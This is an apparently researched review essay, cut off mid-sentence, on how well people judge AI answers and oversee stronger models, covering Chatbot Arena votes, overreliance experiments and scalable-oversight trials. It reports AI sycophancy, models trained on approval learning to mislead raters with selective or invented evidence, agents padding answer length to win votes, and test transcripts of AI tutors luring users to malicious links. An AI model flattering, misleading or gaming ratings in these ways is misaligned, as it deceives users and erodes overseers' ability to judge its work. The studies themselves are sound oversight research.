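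Readers might instead judge an answer by its sources. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested this on the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, scoring them for accuracy and completeness against physicians' criteria. Summaries whose sources did better on a common checklist for health websites, which covers things like authorship and disclosure, did not score higher (the correlation was −0.05). Neither did summaries that were better supported by the pages they cited.

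Checking what a summary says would also miss most of the problems, because 89% of the points that the summaries lost for accuracy and completeness were for missing content. Omissions can be harmful. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) gives the example of an alcoholic who asks how to quit drinking and isn't told that withdrawal can be physically dangerous.

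### Legal advice from lawyers and chatbots

Laypeople also tend to favor AI when they read legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) gave people in Britain answers to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, half by lawyers and half by ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 to 9, 50 people who didn't know the source rated their willingness to act on the AI's advice at 7.23 and on the lawyers' at 6.74. A second group of 78 people favored the AI's advice by a smaller margin. When people were told the source, they were about equally willing to act on either.

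Nobody scored the advice for accuracy, so the study doesn't show that people preferred worse advice. But some of the answers conflict on important points. One person asked about a metal fence that the council had told them to replace with a plain timber one. The AI advised them to comply. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its color or material unless the property is specially protected. If the lawyer was right, someone who followed the AI's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

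The AI's advice also sounded legally precise because it cited numbered sections of planning law. Relevant and irrelevant citations look much the same to a layperson. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers are especially vulnerable because they ask the kind of questions most likely to produce errors and are least able to detect them. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but interviews in *Law at Your Fingertips* (2026) offer some support. Most laypeople who got legal information from Chinese video platforms had never noticed a problem with its quality, while people who knew more about law had concerns. Human creators made the videos, so the difficulty isn't specific to AI.

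### When experts prefer the AI

Professionals sometimes prefer the AI's work too. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read pairs of diagnostic discussions of the same case, one by an AI called CaBot and one by the expert who had discussed the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Without knowing the source, they rated CaBot's discussions higher for overall quality, justification, citations and how engaging they were for learners. Telling AI text from human text is a different ability from judging its quality. These physicians named the source correctly in only 26% of trials, while a third group of laypeople tested by Schneiders and colleagues did better than chance.

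In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), raters likewise scored a human expert's advice on a consumer complaint below the advice of every AI model tested. A preference for AI therefore doesn't by itself show that lay readers have been fooled. But both studies measured how good the work seemed, so raters could have given a high score to a well-argued diagnosis that was wrong.

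Questions with known answers test the experts more reliably. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 70.8% of such questions correctly on their own. After seeing an AI's answer and its sources, they got 82.6% right. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and abandoned 23 of their 521 right ones. The physicians could often recognize a better answer than their own. But they got more than a quarter of the questions wrong unaided, so a physician's opinion is a fallible standard for judging laypeople.

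## Public votes on AI models and training on human approval

In the comparisons above, researchers recruited the readers and usually chose what the readers would judge. Public voting sites let anyone ask AI models their own questions and judge the answers. These sites collect far more judgments. Buyers use them to choose models, and developers train models on similar judgments.

### From votes to ratings

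The best-known site is Chatbot Arena, now Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo system in chess. If D is model A's rating minus model B's, the chance that a voter who picks a winner picks A is

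P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For example, if A is rated 100 points higher, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes. A 10-point lead means winning only 51.4%. Christiano and colleagues used the same formula, on a different scale, to train their reward model.

The formula assumes that one number per model is enough to predict every matchup. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) and found that voters choose the higher-rated of two closely related models more often than the ratings predict. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard order.

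This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters' tastes affect their choices less. An overseer may therefore find it easier to compare two versions of one system than two unrelated systems. But voters also declared more ties between versions of one model (44%, against 35% for unrelated models), and a large majority can still favor the wrong answer.

### What style control can separate

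A model can win votes with long, neatly formatted answers. To adjust for this, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The logarithm of A's odds of winning becomes

(ln 10 / 400) × D + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄,

where each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is a coefficient estimated from the votes. The differences are proportional, so 40 words against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. The new ratings predict how often each model would win if both answers had the same style.

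The adjustment moved small models such as GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the votes if the two were otherwise evenly matched.

This doesn't show that voters were wrong to prefer longer answers. As Li and colleagues point out, an answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and better. If voters choose it because the reasoning is right, the regression still credits some of the win to length, and style control then removes real quality from the rating. Any surface cue that the regression leaves out has the opposite effect, because it stays in the rating and looks like quality. LMArena, as the site was then known, later added emoji and emotional tone to the features, in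 *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

The coefficients also can't cleanly separate features that tend to appear together. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where Zilinskas works. When bold text was the only feature in the model, an increase of one standard deviation in its use was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. That figure fell to 19% after they added other formatting, and to 11% after they also added length and measures of language.

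If style control removed only bias, the adjusted ratings should agree better with tests of ability than the raw ratings do. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this for 38 models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. Controlling for formatting gave 0.70, and controlling for every feature gave 0.64. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 is well within the margin of error, so there is no sign that controlling for formatting helped. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings.

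A better test would change an answer's length while holding its content fixed. The rewritten documents in JudgmentBench came closer to this, though the longer versions may have differed in content too. Preferences for length may also depend on the voters and the task. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no reliable preference for longer answers among people voting on SciArena, a site for scientific questions, although AI judges did prefer them.

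### Votes on ten models with benchmark scores

Votes are more informative when researchers also know how the models perform on tests. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each spent up to six days turning the same base model into an assistant. People then compared the ten assistants, and a version of the model trained by NVIDIA, in blind votes at a conference and online. The researchers discarded votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers. Voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off-topic.

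In 999 votes that picked a winner between two answers of different lengths, the longer answer won 72% of the time. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Voters may often have been right to reject the shorter answer, since about a fifth of the lowest-rated model's answers had fewer than 150 characters, which is too short for many questions.

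Huang and colleagues based the ratings and style coefficients on 795 votes, excluding conversations in which the models could search the web. The coefficient was 0.29 for lists, 0.22 for bold text and 0.17 for length. In an otherwise even contest, an advantage of one standard deviation on one of these features would win about 57%, 56% or 54% of the votes, respectively. But in a second round of voting two weeks later, the coefficient was 0.39 for length and about zero for bold text. A few hundred votes are evidently too few to determine which feature voters respond to.

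The votes did carry information about capability. Huang and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version each assistant closed on 12 benchmarks. This progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, or 0.72 with style control. At that level of correlation, roughly three in four pairs of assistants fall in the same order on both measures.

These correlations count against the strongest criticism of voting sites. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than performance in long tasks with real consequences. If persuasiveness were unrelated to capability, a correlation of 0.73 would be unlikely even with only ten models, and the French votes gave nearly the same figure with 38 models. However, most benchmarks don't test long tasks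 with real consequences either, so the criticism may still be right about such tasks.

Agreement also varied by benchmark. Human ratings correlated at 0.95 with scores on WildBench, in which an AI judge scores answers to ordinary requests, but at only 0.10 with scores on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The model with the best AIME score came eighth of ten in the votes. It sometimes reasoned for so long that it reached its limit before answering, so voters may have had good reason to dislike it. Even so, someone choosing a model for difficult mathematics would have learned little from the votes.

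### Predicting people's choices without seeing the work

A reward model can learn to predict people's choices without learning to judge the work. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which people watched a video, read two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it and picked the more accurate one. Researchers test AI judges on how well they predict these choices, assuming that a judge must check the descriptions against the video to predict them.

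Yang, Ma and colleagues built a predictor that used only the lengths of the two descriptions and which AI systems had written them. It scored 65.8 on an accuracy measure where guessing scores about 50. An AI judge trained on the videos, sound and text scored 66.8. Length alone scored 56.1, so most of the predictor's success came from the identities of the systems. The trained judge wasn't given the systems' names but could have recognized their styles, since a simple word-counting program identified which system wrote a description 99.5% of the time.

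These results don't show that people ignored the videos. If one system describes emotions more accurately than another, careful viewers will usually prefer its descriptions, and anyone who knows which system wrote each description can predict that preference without watching the videos.

In about a third of the pairs, people preferred the description from the system that usually did worse. The trained judges still picked the usual winner in 63% to 80% of these cases. Only one person judged each pair, so some of the human choices may have been mistakes. But if those choices were right, a reward model that learned the same shortcut would favor a familiar style even when the description was wrong.

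### Training on approval

Training on human preferences can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tells people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of task. They also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched their views, and that people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

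Wen and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval can also make errors harder to catch. Raters had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text or its solutions to programming problems. They approved more of the model's work after it was trained, but the work was not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs. The model had learned, for example, to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, although nobody had told it to mislead anyone.

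The raters had little time. A company could give its own raters more, but users who click a thumbs-up button usually spend even less. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company's tests with users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before releasing models.

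In the second stage of RSI Arena, in October 2026, each agent received the votes on the 213 to 276 comparisons that involved its own model, along with the comparisons themselves, and had three more days to improve the model. Nine of the ten agents trained their models on this feedback. Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's version in the style-controlled ratings. The median gain was 28 points, enough to raise a model's share of the votes from 50% to 54%. On benchmarks, the median gain was only 2% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version.

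The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved most. It went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's version to 35 behind, which raised its expected share of votes against that version from 23% to 45%. Its typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but its benchmark progress rose by only four points. One agent decided that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its model to write more. Another used a reward model to choose between versions of its model. By the agent's own measurements, the reward model predicted votes about as well as answer length did.

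Some agents also learned from the votes that their models gave incomplete answers, refused needlessly and repeated themselves, and they changed their training to fix these problems. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points without writing longer answers, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra kept its rank while its typical answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305.

Unlike Wen and colleagues, Huang and colleagues did not measure how often people accepted wrong answers, so the higher ratings don't show that the models misled anyone. An answer can become more complete or easier to use without the model doing better on benchmarks. The agents also had extra training time, so the votes may not account for all of the improvement. The largest decline in safety, in which one model became much more willing to help with harmful requests, can't be attributed to the votes because that model's agent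 was the only one that had not trained on the feedback.

After the second stage, the correlation between benchmark progress and style-controlled ratings was 0.30, down from 0.72. We would expect this if the agents had learned to please voters in ways that had little to do with capability. But with only ten models, a drop of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Whether votes still separate the strongest models

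Voters might lose the ability to rank models as the models improve. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for changes in voters by studying 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher than earlier ones.

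Voters graded the same work more harshly over time, but their rankings were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model won about two thirds of decisive votes, and this share showed no trend. An AI company that collects "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels over several years could therefore mistake rising standards for a decline in its model. Chen and colleagues show that the company could correct most of the drift by having people judge some unchanged models in each period.

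However, Chen and colleagues defined the stronger model by its rating, which comes from the same votes. A stable share therefore shows that voters kept agreeing with the overall ranking, but not that the ranking was right. The data also end in August 2024, well before today's strongest models were released.

Leading models can have nearly identical ratings. In a sample table in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, five 2025 models from four companies are within about eight points of one another, and their margins of error overlap. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first of the five would beat the last in only about 51% of decisive votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, if carefully chosen, can change which models rank highest.

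Two models can have similar ratings even when one is clearly better on some questions. Suppose voters choose the better model 80% of the time on the hardest 5% of questions and are evenly split on the rest. It will win 51.5% of the votes overall, which gives it a lead of about 10 rating points. The lead could be just as small if the model were better on far more questions but voters could rarely tell. A rating averaged over all questions doesn't show which explanation is correct.

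Some recent rankings look wrong. On the French site in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 15th and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 5th, although the Pro model scores much higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (about 155 against 140). Style control lowered them to 27th and 12th, which still left the Flash model ahead. It also moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first. Voters may have had reasons to prefer the Flash model for everyday questions, but its higher rank is weak evidence of which model is more capable.

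Zilinskas and colleagues found no clear sign that voters relied more on formatting when judging the best models, as we might expect if they could no longer judge the content of the answers. An extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 13.5% higher odds of winning among the top-rated models, compared with 20.3% among the lowest-rated. Headers mattered slightly more among the top-rated models, while longer lists were associated with lower odds. But the votes also determined which models were top-rated or lowest-rated, and voters could have been relying on other cues, such as a confident tone.

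None of these studies checked votes between the strongest models against an independent ground truth. Researchers could do this by adding hard questions with known answers to a voting site and counting how often voters chose the correct answer when the two models disagreed.

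## Experiments in which people must decide when to trust a better AI

People who use an AI at work more often have to weigh its answer against their own opinion than compare two AI answers, as voters on a public site do. Researchers study this by giving a person and an AI the same questions, usually ones the AI gets right more often than the person does, and letting the person decide when to defer. The person can err by accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, which is called overreliance, or by rejecting it when it is correct.

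How much each mistake costs depends on how good the AI is. Suppose every question has two options and the AI is right with probability a. If the person rejects a share r of its right answers and a share c of its wrong ones, their final accuracy is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c.

Someone who reviews an AI's answers will be more accurate than the AI alone only if the number of wrong answers they correct exceeds the number of right answers they reject. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the person rejects 10% of its right answers, they must correct more than 23% of its wrong ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same person would be less accurate than the AI even if they corrected every error.

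### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Early experiments asked whether people trust algorithms more or less than they trust other people. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) summarizes two findings that seem to conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistakes. This became known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found that an algorithm's judgment influenced people more than a human's did, and called this algorithm appreciation. Experts discounted the algorithm's advice more than laypeople did.

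The findings are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and then lose trust in them after seeing them make errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also found greater trust in AI, in an experiment with chatbots. Participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, so the AI may have been trusted more only because it argued better.

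To do well, though, people need to know which of the AI's answers to accept, whether or not they like algorithms in general.

### Sending the AI's hardest questions to people

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people and an AI together could outperform the AI alone, which researchers call complementarity. More than 420 people who were not domain experts answered questions from existing tests. Some questions required web research, reading a long story, solving puzzles or knowing graduate-level science. Others showed a transcript and asked whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. Participants could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

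Xu and colleagues scored 1,586 questions, using 40% to tune their methods and the other 952 to measure the results. On those 952, the majority answer of up to three people was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model, GPT-5-mini. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so both were right on about 41%, only the model on 28%, and neither on 22%. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would have scored about 78%. Switching from the model's answer to the human one at random would have lost, on average, about three right answers for every one gained.

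Xu and colleagues replaced the perfect referee with a rule based on confidence. The model's answer stood if the model's confidence reached a threshold, and otherwise the human answer could replace it. The best versions, which also used people's confidence, scored 69.3%. That was a gain of 0.4 points, or four questions out of 952, which could easily be luck. Three of the four were web research questions and one was a science question.

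Routing by confidence, which sends the model's low-confidence questions to people, works only if people beat the model on those questions, and here they didn't. On the 122 test questions with the lowest confidence for their type, the model was right 37.7% of the time and the majority answer among people was right 35.2% of the time. Questions that were hard for the model were mostly hard for people too. The 122 included only 19 of the roughly 85 questions on which people could have corrected the model. On most of the others, the model was wrong but its confidence was not especially low.

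For the suspicious-behavior questions, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right. But in two of the three sets of transcripts, people and the model tended to make different errors. In one set, people noticed when an assistant steered the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the model noticed suspicious links. Assigning each kind of threat to whichever of the two spots it better might therefore work, but Xu and colleagues noticed the pattern after seeing the answers and would need new transcripts to test it.

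Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had more success with a single task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they had people and a web-searching AI check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while the human raters' majority verdict was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences (14.6% of the total) where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

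Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.62 because it was among the best for these same sentences, which probably exaggerates the gain a little. The gain was still statistically significant. It occurred because low confidence picked out sentences that people could check better than the AI could, whereas in the study by Xu and colleagues it mostly picked out questions that were too hard for everyone.

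### Two suggestions, or many smaller questions

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve people's answers to the low-confidence questions by showing some participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the model. The suggestions helped mainly by passing on the model's correct answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points (from 43.5% to 60.9%) on questions the model had right, but by 5.3 points (from 19.3% to 24.6%) on questions it had wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance.

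Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.5. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. On average, though, people shown wrong suggestions did no worse than people shown none. The harm was confined to particular questions. In the full low-confidence set of 191 questions, there were 15 that unaided people got right but people shown two wrong suggestions got wrong. Over half of these 15 were web research questions, where accepting a suggestion saves a tedious search. Some people also settled on the first suggestion when the second was correct.

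Other participants worked on questions that the model had split into an average of about nine parts. The model answered every part, participants had to answer any part where the model's confidence was below 0.8, and the model then combined the results. The table shows how many of the 122 questions each approach got right, based on the majority answer.

| Type of question | Number | People alone | People with split questions | Model alone |
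|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Puzzles and other reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Suspicious behavior | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |

Splitting questions into parts worked best when they required several separate facts, since a person could look up each one. People contributed little to the gain on long stories because they received almost no requests for help from the model. On some science questions, the model assigned high confidence to every part and still reached a wrong answer. The samples are small, so only the largest differences mean much.

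The way the model split up questions explains the failure on suspicious behavior. In one transcript, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the question into ten smaller ones about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously. An overseer who sees only the smaller questions can answer all of them correctly and still miss the suspicious behavior.

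### Evidence, verdicts and long explanations

Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of showing raters the AI's work on the sentences it was least sure about. The most useful display showed only search results and quotations that the AI had selected as evidence, without the AI's verdict. When that verdict was right, raters who saw this display were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, so the evidence did not detectably reduce their accuracy.

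Raters who saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence were right 84% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, they were about as accurate as unaided raters. Showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts had no clear effect, whether the AI was right or wrong.

Showing the evidence alone may have worked because raters had nothing to defer to, so they had to read the quotations and reach their own verdict. This method suits questions that a layperson can settle by reading a source, such as when a film came out. It would help much less with a medical or legal question if the rater couldn't understand the evidence.

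When Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with the evidence display, the majority verdict on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this rise, because many of these raters may have had more of it than those who produced the 89.3% result. In a later round, individual raters working without help judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% at the start. By then the evidence display no longer helped, and the display with the verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

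Explanations can increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers from older models and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which people couldn't see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. This measure works like a two-option test, so it converts to a d′ of about 0.3 for people and 1.0 for the models.

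Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in answers with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, than in answers with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A". But the extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, on which they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

Wording that matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low, helped people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But it didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions, because people can know that an answer is probably wrong without knowing the right one. When participants replaced a model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

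People can also stay confident when their accuracy drops sharply. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about online videos. One group had an AI assistant that answered properly for two rounds, then gave plausible wrong answers in the third because the researchers had instructed it to. In that round, participants who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video were right only about 20% of the time, around 30 percentage points below similar people with no AI. Those who had watched it lost only five to nine points. Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition.

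*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people who checked facts with AI help were overconfident when they were wrong. An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor sign of whether they have checked the AI's answer.

### Rejecting a lie detector's accusations

Participants in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) trusted the AI too little, whereas people in the experiments so far mostly trusted it too much. The 373 participants each judged ten short accounts of events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline, half of which contained lies. They saw an AI lie detector's verdict on each account, from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and gave their own verdict on the same scale. Some participants learned that the detector was right 89% of the time, and others that it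 was right 54% of the time. The detector was fictitious, which let the researchers set its accuracy exactly.

Participants with the better detector scored 0.76 on the measure of discrimination that Steyvers and colleagues used, while the detector scored 0.90. Their d′ was about 1.0, but would have been about 1.8 if they had copied the detector. Participants with the weaker detector scored 0.57 and that detector scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

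Participants were most reluctant to follow the better detector when it called an account a lie. Their verdicts were then on average 17 points closer to "true" than the detector's, whereas they were less than 3 points closer to "lie" when it called an account true. The gap after a lie verdict also grew with the detector's confidence. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people normally assume honesty and hesitate to call someone a liar.

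Part of that growth is arithmetic, because a participant who ignored the detector and answered +5 every time would be 10 points away from a verdict of −5 but 50 points from a verdict of −45. Larger gaps therefore don't prove that confidence itself made people less willing to follow the detector. The loss of accuracy is stronger evidence, because it shows that people's changes made good advice worse.

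The design may also understate how much such rejection would reduce accuracy in practice. Loconte and colleagues assigned the detector's confidence at random, so its confident verdicts were no more reliable than its less confident ones. If a real detector were more accurate when it was more confident, people who rejected its most confident accusations would be discarding its most reliable advice. On the other hand, participants were not rewarded for accuracy, and their mistakes harmed no one.

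### What people believe about their own accuracy

After the task, Loconte and colleagues asked participants to compare their performance with the detector's on a scale from 1 (the detector did better) to 10 (the participant did better). Those who had seen the 54% detector averaged 6.51. Those who had seen the 89% detector averaged 5.95, still slightly above the midpoint of 5.5, although they knew its accuracy and research suggests that laypeople detect lies at about chance level. This group also rated the average person slightly above the detector.

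Participants who rated themselves higher also departed further from the detector's verdicts (a correlation of 0.34). This fits the idea that people reject good advice because they overrate themselves. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated themselves highly to justify their earlier decisions.

A similar link appeared in an experiment by He and colleagues, in which 249 people solved logical reasoning problems with AI advice. Participants who overestimated their own performance relied less on the AI and so missed correct advice. This extends the earlier findings on how poorly people recognize skill above their own, because someone who doesn't see their own errors has little reason to defer to the AI.

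Correcting people's view of their own ability didn't reliably help them decide when to defer to the AI. A study by He and colleagues gave some participants a tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. Their self-assessments became more accurate, but those who had overrated themselves did not reliably get better at deciding when to defer, and those who had underrated themselves got worse. The researchers suspect that the second group, on learning they were better than they had thought, wrongly concluded that they were also better than the AI.

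People also misjudge the work they do with an AI's help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues that used logic problems like those on the American law school admission test. In the first experiment, AI help raised scores by about three points, but participants overestimated their scores by about four. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, but this pattern was weaker or absent, possibly because everyone was judging polished answers that were partly the AI's.

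### How much feedback it takes

If people can't tell good advice from bad by reading it, they might still learn from an AI's record. Jones and colleagues tested this with students who answered 30 difficult two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, a question the student felt unsure about, it always argued against the student's answer.

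Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted their trust based on the AI's record. On the last question, an AI that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In a second experiment, where students got no feedback, the three AIs persuaded about the same share of them (90%, 88% and 89%, respectively).

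The earlier results came from separate experiments, so Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison with randomly assigned groups, this time ending with a question that the student had answered correctly and confidently. With feedback, 67% of students abandoned their correct answer after advice from the AI that had always been right, compared with 21% for the AI that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ reliably.

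Students' trust started high and fell when they saw the AI make errors. In the first experiment, students sided with the AI that was always right in 80% of disagreements in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For the AI that was always wrong, the share fell from 56% to 35%. Four errors in a row reduced trust but did not eliminate it, particularly when students had no firm opinion of their own.

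Students had some ability to judge the arguments themselves. In the first conversation, about a question they had felt sure of, the AI changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. On questions they were unsure about, where they most needed advice, the AI was equally persuasive whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one.

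Repetition without feedback doesn't seem to help in simpler settings either. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation. Participants received no explicit feedback and showed no overall sign of learning over time.

The students with feedback had an easy task, because they only had to tell an AI that was always right from one that was always wrong. Learning that an AI is somewhat better than oneself takes longer. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the AI alone was right on 28% of questions and the person alone on 9%. At those rates, after four questions with feedback, the AI would be ahead about 59% of the time, level 28% and behind 13%. The person would need about 30 questions for a 95% chance of seeing the AI ahead. If the rates were 10% and 5%, it would take about 180. Even then, the person would know only which of them is better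 on average, not which of the AI's answers to reject.

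## Trials of methods that help weaker judges oversee stronger systems

Overseers who can't reliably tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones might do better with a procedure to follow. Researchers have had them cross-examine the AI, listen to two AIs debate, or rule out wrong answers without naming the right one. To test such a procedure, researchers need a task that the overseers can't judge but someone else can.

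### Sandwiching

In 2021, Cotra proposed a design for these tests called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or from anything experts have written. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training have to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. When the non-experts think they have succeeded, experts check the results. If the experts find failures, the researchers revise the method and try again. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to check the results when a system outperforms every expert.

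*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test, in a simplified form. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialized knowledge. The other answered questions about 5,000-word stories and had five minutes for each, although reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes. Everyone answered 100 questions with the AI's help and another 100 alone.

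| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people using the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher on both tasks than the model's best result on its own. They also developed sensible ways to check its answers. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked it up. For the exam questions, they asked about each option in a new conversation and looked for inconsistencies.

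The table covers only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had scored higher without help (84% and 89%) than the model. The design requires people weaker than the model, but the excluded people were the ones the model was least likely to help. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real overseers usually cannot. They sometimes accepted false claims that were stated confidently. When the group's weighted vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

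### Why copying the model is the score to beat

The participants might have done nearly as well on the exam questions without checking the model at all. Suppose each person knew the answer to some questions and guessed among the four options on the rest. To score 57% alone, they would have to know about 43% of the answers. If they then copied the model on the other 57% of questions, and it was right on 57% of those, their total would be

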